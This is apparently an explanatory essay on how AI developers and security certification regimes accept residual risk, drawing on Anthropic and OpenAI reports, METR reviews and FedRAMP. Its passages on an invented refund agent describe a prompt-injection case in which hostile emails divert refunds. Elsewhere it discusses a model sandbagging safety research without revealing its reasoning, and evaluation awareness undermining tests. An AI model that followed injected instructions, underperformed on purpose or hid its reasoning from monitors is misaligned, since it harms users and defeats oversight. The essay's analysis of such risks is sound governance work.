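The limit of 30 makes the statement easy to prove wrong. If the expected figure of 17 is right, the count will exceed 30 in about one month in a thousand. If the true rate is near the upper bound, the count will exceed 30 almost every month, so the manager will know by the end of the first month.

Writers tend to leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its list of safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time. Six months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 those classifiers had not run on any traffic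 through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

Anthropic used a model to search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that neither its own teams nor red-teaming exercises accounted for. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, Anthropic raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely. It had not considered the contractor platforms in the February report. If the report had included the assumption "the classifiers run on all traffic, including our contractors'", an engineer could have checked it and found it false.

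### OpenAI's framework and the EU Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. When it finds the risk acceptable, it documents why, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

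These duties closely follow the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Code, a developer sorts each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and explains how it uses them, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer then includes this justification in its model report to the EU's AI Office. Delaney and colleagues note that the report must also describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. If the developer has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it must update the report. Officials can therefore go through the list of conditions and ask whether any of them has come true.

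The Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's tiers don't determine that either. Tier 3 for cyber offence covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 Preparedness Framework used nearly the same words for its "Critical" level. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released it with extra safeguards, so it didn't consider the residual risk unacceptable just because the model had reached the highest tier. The decision depended on how well the safeguards worked, and the framework's section on accepting risk sets no measurable threshold for that.

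The Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. The definition of severe harm is clear, but it's hard to think of an observation that would show the risk was not sufficiently minimized. Even a disaster wouldn't prove it, since a one-in-a-million event can happen in the first year. A claim such as "a team of experts needs at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak" covers much less, but outsiders could disprove it within a week. A developer that writes "sufficiently minimized" should add two or three claims of this kind and explain why they matter to the larger one.

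OpenAI is more specific about safety margins. It gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI follows this rule, and it did with Astra in August. It also treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because users may later get more out of the model than the testers did. On harmful manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A sign-off authority would therefore have little evidence on this risk before launch.

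### Anthropic's "very low" and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published a series of risk ratings since 2025, so readers can see how it uses its rating terms. The first, in a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. The later ratings below cover the same danger, with some changes of scope. The April rating comes from the *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026).

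| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | All models, including an unreleased one | Low |

For the June rating, the system card's summary originally described the risk as "low", while a later section described it as "very low". Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" on June 25. Without a definition of either label, nobody outside the company could have worked out from the evidence which was right.

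In August the rating did change, because of the cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose "low" to reflect greater uncertainty. Senior staff had argued for both ratings. Adding a margin for uncertainty is sensible, and the EU Code requires one. But if the same arguments can support either rating, a reader can't tell what evidence would raise the rating to "medium". thezvi, who would lean towards "medium", complains that no strict definition separates the three levels.

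Anthropic could define terms such as "very low" without claiming much precision. It might say that "very low" means most of its reviewers put the chance below one in 10,000 a year, and publish how widely their estimates varied. The number would still be a judgement, but reviewers could disagree about it openly, and readers could tell what a change from one report to the next meant.

METR's reviews show how much the evidence behind a rating can matter. METR (2026) reviewed the February sabotage report with access to the unredacted text and agreed the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was with the alignment assessment, the set of tests Anthropic used to look for harmful tendencies in the model. METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and suspected there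 was more. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR was more critical of a different section of February's main risk report, which rated the risk from automated research as "very low". Anthropic's older tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the rating depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the chance was very low.

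Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct this. METR also worried that following up only with employees who gave worrying answers could push the results towards lower risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure here. It recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting participants enter their own percentage.

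METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had largely automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

A correct rating can have inadequate evidence behind it. This matters more before a launch than after one, because the sign-off authority doesn't yet have months of uneventful use, which would be good evidence. METR's independence was limited because the terms of the pilot let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

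### Absolute and marginal risk

A rating also depends on whether it measures marginal or absolute risk. In the February report, Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices.

The case for using marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If criminals can already get the same help from a free model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. If fraudsters used to trick the invented retailer's human staff out of $2,000 a month, replacing those staff with the agent adds only $1,300 to the expected loss, and the manager could reasonably weigh that figure against the agent's benefits.

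The objection is that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 10%, the total grows to 2.6 times its starting level, even though every developer can describe its own contribution as modest. The comparison is also easy to get wrong, because a rival model with the same test scores may have better safeguards or far fewer users. If developers measure their risk against the latest rival model, one careless release makes all their products look safer.

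OpenAI partly avoids this by using a fixed date. Its threshold for known biological and chemical threats is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can't change the baseline. But the comparison becomes less informative as more models exceed what a novice could do in 2021. OpenAI also still allows for an argument based on marginal risk. When it announced its 2025 framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

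It is better to report both marginal and absolute risk, as Anthropic does, because a company deciding about one model needs the marginal figure, while a government that wants to know whether the industry as a whole is becoming more dangerous needs the absolute one. In the sabotage section, though, Anthropic gives a single rating, "very low but not negligible", and says that it holds in both senses. Readers can't tell from this how much of the reassurance comes from the comparison with other companies. A developer that argues from marginal risk should state the absolute risk separately.

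### Safety cases

The evidence for a residual-risk statement may be scattered over hundreds of pages of test results. A safety case is a structured argument that connects this evidence to the statement. Clymer and colleagues drew one up for an AI assistant. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* gives aviation and nuclear power as examples.

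The author of a safety case starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and continues until each one is small enough for evidence to support directly. For the invented refund agent, the main claim might be that diverted refunds will cost no more than $15,800 a month. It follows from three smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers send at most 5,000 emails a month | The fraud team's count for the old inbox | Someone may publish a working email |
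| At most 1.58% of them succeed | 1 success in 300 attempts in the retest | Real attackers may send different emails |
| Each success costs at most $200 | A limit in the payment tool's code, which engineers have tested | Someone may raise the limit later |

The layout shows that the three claims aren't equally strong. The third is nearly certain, so further tests of the $200 limit would add almost nothing to the case. The second depends on attackers behaving like the testers, which a determined attacker would try to avoid.

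Anthropic doesn't call its own reports "safety cases". In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the company explains that in other fields the term implies rigorous methods and decades of experience with how often things fail. AI safety doesn't have these yet, so Anthropic chose the weaker term "risk report".

The February report still has much of the structure. Anthropic describes eight pathways by which a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and rates how strongly each type of evidence counts against each pathway. It acknowledges that its expectations from training, its alignment tests, its safeguards and its view of the model's limits all support the conclusion for most pathways, and that a major change in any of them could raise the risk substantially. It also lists weaknesses in its monitoring, which didn't cover every internal use of the model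 and hadn't been tested from end to end.

This structure lets a reader work out which conclusions an objection affects, and how much. On one pathway, the model quietly does poor work on safety research often enough to hold the research back. Anthropic rates its monitoring as only weak protection against this, because the model could underperform without writing down its reasons. The one strong protection it lists is the finding that the model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to do this. That finding comes from the alignment assessment, the part of the evidence METR trusted least. METR's doubt therefore weakens the case against this pathway much more than the case against hidden backdoors in code, where ordinary security controls offer some protection even if the assessment is wrong.

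A developer can respond to a weak claim by collecting more evidence for it or by redesigning the system so that less depends on it. The retailer could pay for thousands more test emails and still not know what a determined attacker would send. Its engineers could instead add a rule to the payment tool that stops refunds to new accounts once they total $10,000 in a month. Diverted refunds could then cost at most $10,000 a month, even if every hostile email worked. However, honest customers with new accounts would have to wait for their refunds once the limit was reached.

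## What security certification regimes require

The manager at the invented retailer has a list of findings and a statement of residual risk, but no established procedure for turning them into a decision. Computer security has several such procedures. US federal agencies must formally authorise the systems they use. Governments certify products such as smartcard chips under the Common Criteria. EU financial regulators make selected banks pay for attacks on their own live systems.

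| | US federal authorisation | Common Criteria | Threat-led testing of banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An independent assessor, usually paid by the cloud company | A licensed laboratory, paid by the manufacturer | Outside specialists or, at some banks, the bank's own staff |
| What records the results | An assessment report or, since 2026, summaries in the company's security record | An evaluation technical report | Separate reports by the attackers and the defenders |
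| Who decides | One official at the agency that uses the system | A certification body | The financial authority, but only on whether the test was done properly |
| What happens to open flaws | The official accepts them or demands repairs | They block the certificate if the stated attacker could exploit them | The bank writes a plan to repair them |
| When approval lapses | On a date the official sets, or at a regular review | After five years at most, as a rule, in the EU scheme | It doesn't, but the next test is normally due within three years |

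### US federal authorisation

Federal agencies follow NIST's Risk Management Framework. Assessors check whether a system's safeguards work and record their findings in a security assessment report. After engineers repair some of the flaws, the assessors test the repairs and add the new results without changing the original ones, so a reader can see what failed the first time. The remaining weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists the planned repairs and their deadlines.

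A senior manager at the agency, called the authorizing official, reads these documents and decides whether the system may operate. Staff can help analyse the risk, but the framework forbids the official from delegating the decision to accept it. The authorization comes with conditions and an end date. An agency that monitors a system closely enough can drop the end date, but the official must then decide at regular intervals whether the risk is still acceptable. An accepted flaw stays in the assessment report, and staff watch for changes that would make it more dangerous.

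Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has let agencies that want the same cloud service share one assessment instead of each starting from scratch. Under the older process, described in FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, the cloud company kept a list of open weaknesses on an official template, and each agency's official still issued a separate authorization.

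New rules in June 2026 changed much of this. After a year of pilots, FedRAMP opened a route called 20x to all cloud companies and announced that the older route, Rev5, would take no new applications from June 11, 2027 (*Propelling Change*, 2026). Rev5 relies mainly on documented plans, while 20x relies mainly on measured outcomes. FedRAMP also now calls its own approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization", to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). Under FedRAMP's *Agency Specific Rules*, agencies must still complete their own authorization when they use a certified service.

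FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) removes the separate security assessment report. Instead, the assessor gives the cloud company a short summary for each security measure and an overall summary that includes failures and disputes. The company puts these into its own documents, chiefly a "Security Decision Record" that it keeps up to date. It may reformat the assessor's words but not change their meaning, and the assessor must check that it hasn't. This keeps the findings next to the decisions they affect and avoids relying on a separate report, which soon becomes useless if nobody updates it. But it also means that customers read the findings in a document written by the company under assessment, so they rely heavily on the assessor's check.

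Assessors have to check whether the company implemented each measure as documented and whether the measure works. For a firewall, they confirm that the rules are in place and that it blocks traffic. For the hypothetical refund agent, they would confirm that a clerk sees every refund above $50, then find out how many fraudulent ones the clerk approves. FedRAMP tells assessors that documentation "cannot prove that a measure exists or works". It also asks them to report where a measure failed, where evidence for it was lacking and where the company disputes the finding. An AI developer's report could separate the same three cases, since a monitor that doesn't work calls for a different response than one that hasn't been shown to work.

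FedRAMP has four classes, A to D, and companies in every class except A, the lowest, need an independent assessment every year. On the Rev5 route, class B assessments must cover penetration testing, while class C and D assessments must cover both independent penetration testers and red-team exercises.

### Flaws that become "accepted"

The 2026 rules also changed how open flaws are tracked. The plan of action and milestones now belongs to the agency, which should list only its own tasks and the risks it accepts. The cloud company keeps its own list of vulnerabilities, which agencies consult. FedRAMP's *Agency Plans of Action and Milestones* explains that applying the old spreadsheet to commercial services had created a lot of manual tracking "without always improving risk decisions".

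FedRAMP (2026) defines a vulnerability as "accepted" if the company doesn't intend to repair or fully offset it, or has failed to do so within the maximum period for overdue flaws. A flaw can therefore become "accepted" because a deadline passed, without anyone having decided that it was tolerable. Under the Risk Management Framework, by contrast, someone must personally decide to accept a risk.

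The agency's official is supposed to read the company's list and decide whether to keep using the service. But FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends that agencies generally review only the overdue and accepted flaws with a potential impact rated above 2, unless the company recommends action or the agency's own system is high-risk. This is sensible triage for an agency that uses fifty cloud services, but it means some flaws will be open and officially accepted without any customer having read about them.

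The invented retailer could easily make the same mistake. If the new order lookup is delayed from June to September and the agent goes live anyway, somebody will be tempted to change the disclosure finding from "open" to "accepted" to tidy the list. The report should keep "overdue" as a separate status and print a name and a date beside every finding marked "accepted".

### Approval that has to be kept up

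A FedRAMP certification has no single expiry date. The company undergoes an assessment every year and sends its customers a quarterly report on incidents, major changes and the vulnerabilities it has accepted. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules, an agency must alert FedRAMP if such a report worries the agency's authorizing official enough that the official would probably withdraw the authorization.

A company can also lose its certification by failing to meet a new requirement. The vulnerability rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, six months earlier than planned, because CISA ordered agencies in June to repair flaws according to risk. FedRAMP (2026) will let companies that aren't ready keep their certification until March 7, 2027, under a corrective action plan that all agencies hear about. After that, it will revoke their certification.

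Changes to the service matter more for AI. FedRAMP sorts significant changes into three types, according to a summary by Davis Wright Tremaine. "Routine recurring" changes, such as ordinary repairs, need no notice. A company reports an "adaptive" change within 10 business days of finishing it. A "transformative" change probably alters earlier judgements about risk. For these, the company must give notice 30 business days before starting, send final plans 10 business days before starting, and report again after finishing and after checking the result.

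Replacing the refund agent's language model would clearly be a transformative change, and blocking one more malicious phrase would be routine. Changes to the system prompt are harder to classify. Adding one sentence to the prompt stopped most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the worst of AISI's simulated scenarios, and an engineer could delete such a sentence in a few seconds. FedRAMP notes that transformative changes typically bring major features and a lot of new documentation. That is a reasonable guide for ordinary software, but an AI developer who classified changes by the work involved would skip retesting the most dangerous ones.

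Test results also become outdated while an application is waiting. FedRAMP (2026) lets a company update an out-of-date initial assessment by having an assessor review only what has changed, unless the assessment is more than nine months old. Reviewing only the changes is risky for a language model, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### The Microsoft authorisation

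The best-documented failure of this system concerns Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. The news organisation ProPublica reconstructed the review of GCC High from internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP then began its own review. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it travels between servers, starting with email alone, but never got the detail they wanted. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours, about 160 a year, and held 18 technical sessions on a product made up of many services. FedRAMP's interim director then ended the review.

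A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at evidence from Microsoft. The team reviewed only two of the services, email and Teams, and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The summary of the team's findings explained that a refusal would affect agencies that were already using it.

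Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has since met the conditions. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that there was no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. He called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". These replies deserve some weight, but the second team reached the same conclusion without the diagrams, which suggests that the dispute was not just about paperwork.

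The decision was a bigger failure than the review, which accurately reported an inconclusive result. Agencies could use the product while the review continued, so each year of delay made it harder to refuse, and FedRAMP eventually gave conditional approval despite the inconclusive result. A staged AI release can go wrong in the same way if customers come to depend on the product before testers finish. In a later article, ProPublica sees a similar danger in the government's rush to adopt AI, since agencies that take up introductory offers such as ChatGPT for $1 may find it hard to leave.

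### Assessors paid by the company they assess

Cloud companies hire and pay their own assessors. FedRAMP knew that this could discourage criticism, so it encouraged assessors to privately share any concerns they didn't want to put in their official reports. Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms that assessed Microsoft's GCC High, had both recommended the product, but according to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both said privately in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft.

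Kratos denies this account. It told ProPublica that it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams, and that its talks with FedRAMP weren't a back channel. Coalfire didn't answer questions. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties. It also says an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding.

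The administration is right about the proper procedure, but its confidence is hard to reconcile with the private channel, since an agency that trusted the official reports would have had little reason to ask for unofficial ones. FedRAMP had some power over the assessors, and put Kratos on a corrective action plan that could have led to the firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

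The roles were also unclear. Bergin argued that if FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should accept their findings or raise its complaints with them. In 2024 a White House memo called for FedRAMP to be an expert body that tests companies' claims. The General Services Administration now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to see that agencies have enough information to decide. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees left, so it may have no other choice. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review and rely on the certification, which was only meant to inform them.

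AI evaluators face a similar conflict even when the developer doesn't pay them, because they need its permission to test the next model. Reading the unedited report helps, and so does giving evaluators the right to publish without the developer's consent, a right METR lacked in its pilot with Anthropic. An easy precaution for the invented retailer is to have the testers report to the manager who carries the risk rather than to the engineers who want to launch.

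### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria require testers to state exactly what they tested and against what kind of attacker. A manufacturer first writes a "security target", which identifies the product version and settings under evaluation (the "target of evaluation"), the threats the product must resist, and the assumptions about where people will use it. A licensed laboratory then looks for weaknesses at one of five levels of vulnerability analysis. The product must withstand attackers with "Basic" attack potential at the first two levels, "Enhanced-Basic" at the third, "Moderate" at the fourth and "High" at the fifth.

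The invented refund diversion scored 5 points on the attack-potential table, or 12 if an attacker first has to know the agent's system prompt. At 5 points, the agent would fail at every level. At 12, it would fail at the third level and above but could pass at the first two, where the evaluator would record the diversion as a residual vulnerability, a weakness that only an attacker stronger than the one tested could exploit.

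The term "residual vulnerability" is useful because it lets evaluators pass a product while acknowledging that a flaw remains. It also shows the reader what would overturn the result. The invented agent recites its system prompt on request, so its vulnerability is exploitable rather than residual.

The laboratory sends its evidence to the certification body in a confidential evaluation technical report, and the body publishes a shorter report with the certificate. Every verdict in the evaluation starts as "inconclusive" and stays that way until the evaluator has enough evidence for a pass or a fail. The product passes overall only if every part passes, so missing evidence can't lead to approval, however long the evaluation takes. Under this rule, the verdict on GCC High would have remained inconclusive. The verdict on the refund agent would have too, because its testers never had the staff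 account they needed to plant text in the order records.

The EU's version, known as EUCC, has applied since February 2025. Of its two grades, "substantial" uses the first two levels of vulnerability analysis and "high" uses the other three. A certificate normally lasts at most five years. If someone finds a new flaw, the manufacturer has to work out whether an attacker of the stated strength could exploit it, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The certificate covers only the version the laboratory evaluated, so an updated product needs a further review.

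### Certified products that failed

In 2017, researchers showed that widely used Infineon chips generated encryption keys so weak that an attacker could work out the secret half. The chips were certified under Common Criteria. Estonia had used them in about 750,000 identity cards and had to suspend the cards' digital certificates until holders updated them.

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed another flaw in Infineon's software. He had extracted a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, by measuring the electromagnetic signals from its chip. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

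If each of those 80 evaluations had had just a 5% independent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95^80, or under 2%. So either each evaluation had almost no chance of finding it, or the laboratories all looked in the same places. The second is quite likely, since they work from shared lists of known attacks. If a standard test leaves something out, repeating it 80 times adds little to the first result.

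The attack required possession of the device, specialist skill and about €11,000 of equipment, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, rated the flaw as moderate. NinjaLab advised people to keep using such devices, because logging in without one is riskier. These points are a fair defence of the product but a weaker defence of the certificate, since the highest certification level is meant to cover attackers with skill and equipment.

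Certification can also delay repairs. When NinjaLab published its attack, Infineon had already corrected the software, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the new version hadn't yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A customer who insisted on a certificate would have had to buy the flawed version. An AI developer bound by a similar rule might hesitate to retrain a model against a new jailbreak, because the retrained model would lose its approval. The EU scheme includes a patch procedure meant to reduce this problem.

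### Threat-led testing of banks

Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, a bank can get confirmation that it properly tested its defences against attackers, but not a certificate for resisting them. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such tests for the financial firms that authorities select, normally at least once every three years.

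A threat-intelligence firm first studies which criminals or states would attack the bank, and how. The red team uses this research to write scenarios, then attacks the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not. If the red team gets stuck, the control team may give it a "leg-up", such as a password or a way into an internal network, so it can spend the remaining weeks on the later steps of the attack. The red team records each leg-up. The invented retailer's testers also had a leg-up, because they could read the system prompt.

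Afterwards the red team reports what it did, and the defenders write a separate report on what they noticed and how they responded. The two sides then replay the attack together. Comparing the reports shows whether the defenders missed a step, saw it and dismissed it, or raised an alarm that nobody answered. AI system cards rarely include anything like the defenders' report. At the retailer, the clerk could note every refund he finds suspicious, without being told about the test. The testers could then compare his notes with their log.

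The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings, a remediation plan and evidence that it followed the rules. The authority replies with an attestation that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can rely on that test instead of ordering their own. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and a bank can receive one even if its red team reached the payment system in a week.

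Because the attestation doesn't depend on the attackers failing, a bank gains nothing by choosing weak ones, and a harder test gives it a better list of repairs. Banks hire the red team themselves, though, so they could still favour an easy one. To limit this, the law sets standards for testers' skill and reputation, requires the largest banks to use external testers, and requires other firms to do so for at least every third test. The authority's staff follow the test as it happens and can withhold the attestation.

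The weak point comes afterwards, because the reports stay confidential. The public can't check whether a bank carried out its remediation plan, and people can easily mistake an attestation for a seal of approval. Secrecy is reasonable while the flaws remain unfixed, but it is harder to defend once the bank has fixed them.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer can adopt four of these practices without waiting for better science. One named person accepts each remaining risk. Testers can return an inconclusive verdict, in which case the system's deployment status does not change until someone resolves the uncertainty. Every approval has an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. The report states which attacker the system should withstand, for example "an outsider who has not seen the system prompt and spends up to a week".

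All four have drawbacks. An inconclusive verdict lets the testers, or anyone who withholds information from them, delay a launch. The rule therefore needs a deadline, after which the developer must either supply what was missing or withdraw the system. If the end date comes round too often, the review can become a formality. A claim that the system resists a certain level of attacker is only a guess unless someone has checked that the red team is at least that skilled.

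Other parts depend on conditions that AI doesn't meet. The Common Criteria are designed for a target that doesn't change, so that evidence about it can accumulate. If a team finds 60% of flaws of a certain kind, four equally good, independent teams will all miss a given flaw only 2.6% of the time. But if a new version arrives before each test, a flaw introduced in the latest version has been through only one test, and the chance that it was missed is 40%. FedRAMP suits AI better in this respect because it is designed for systems that change and requires new evidence when they do.

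Manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies also jointly maintain a mature catalogue of attacks on smartcards. Majumdar and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on the criteria for judging its results. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model at the same nominal level and reach different verdicts. A shared catalogue shows which known attacks a product was tested against, although it can miss some attacks, as the YubiKey flaw showed.

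Clear specifications may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. An evaluator can test "the agent never shows one customer another's details" because everyone can recognise a violation, but to test "the model doesn't give harmful advice", the evaluator must first decide what counts as harmful. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to state, before they build anything, what the system must never be allowed to do. The retailer could write many such statements. The developer of a general-purpose model could write them for a few extreme harms but not for everything its users might ask.

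Sinha and colleagues reject some experts' conclusion that AI needs separate institutions with separate rules. One of their reasons is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. They also point out that security teams have long had to manage flaws nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. They suggest treating such an AI flaw as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. An authorizing official could then accept "prompt injection" as a permanent risk of the refund agent and still require a fix for the attack email that works today.

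At least one AI certification scheme requires adversarial testing. Under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, independent testers must attack the agent at least every three months, and the certificate lasts a year. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025 and also arranges insurance for AI agents. ISO/IEC 42001, a better-known international standard, certifies how an organisation manages AI and doesn't require auditors to run adversarial tests.

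Testing every three months makes sense because the target keeps changing. Insurance may also improve the incentives, because an insurer that certifies a weak agent has to pay when the agent fails, though the insurer also wants to sell policies. The scheme is too new to have a track record, and without an agreed scale of attacker strength, two certified agents may have faced very different attacks. If the invented retailer bought a certified refund agent, the manager should ask for the latest test results, the attacker budget and the settings the testers used. She would still have to test the agent with her own system prompt, payment tool and clerk, because that combination didn't exist when the testers did their work.

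## Who signs, and on what grounds

At the fictional retailer, one manager reads the evidence, decides whether to launch and is accountable for the result. The companies that build the most capable AI models divide this work among several people, so outsiders find it harder to tell who could have stopped a launch and what would have led them to stop it.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

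OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and suggest stronger ones. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk.

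The group can give good advice, but its approval isn't an independent check because it depends on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The leadership can also decide without the group's advice, so the group can't delay a launch by withholding it.

The board is supposed to provide that check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the full board can reverse a decision and order a different one. In an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI accepted that the committee may halt a release even when the company's thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the Foundation's 11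 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have duties to investors as well. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversee the risks for the EU.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, decide whether to deploy a model. Under the 2025 version of that policy, they had to send a decision to deploy, the evidence, and any feedback on that evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust could therefore object before deployment, but the policy didn't require their approval.

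Google DeepMind leaves the decision to committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework names three councils that might approve the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability. A model that has reached such a level can go on general release only after the "appropriate" body has found its safety case adequate. The framework doesn't specify who sits on the councils, who would settle a disagreement between them, or what the board would see. An outsider could name the people who accepted the risk at OpenAI or Anthropic, but not at Google DeepMind.

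OpenAI's arrangements may have changed since 2025. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity separately, and OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin worries that no single team considers all the risks together any more. If that is right, the Safety Advisory Group has to combine separate reports itself and needs more time before a launch.

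On August 18, OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suits the systems it is building. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. The proposal would move part of the sign-off to well before launch, when a model may already be able to do harm inside the company.

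### Capability thresholds as release rules

Under the payment-card industry's scanning rule, a score can lead directly to a refusal, whereas OpenAI's capability thresholds determine how much protection a model needs and people then judge whether it has enough. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

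The 2025 framework has one rule that sounds automatic. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

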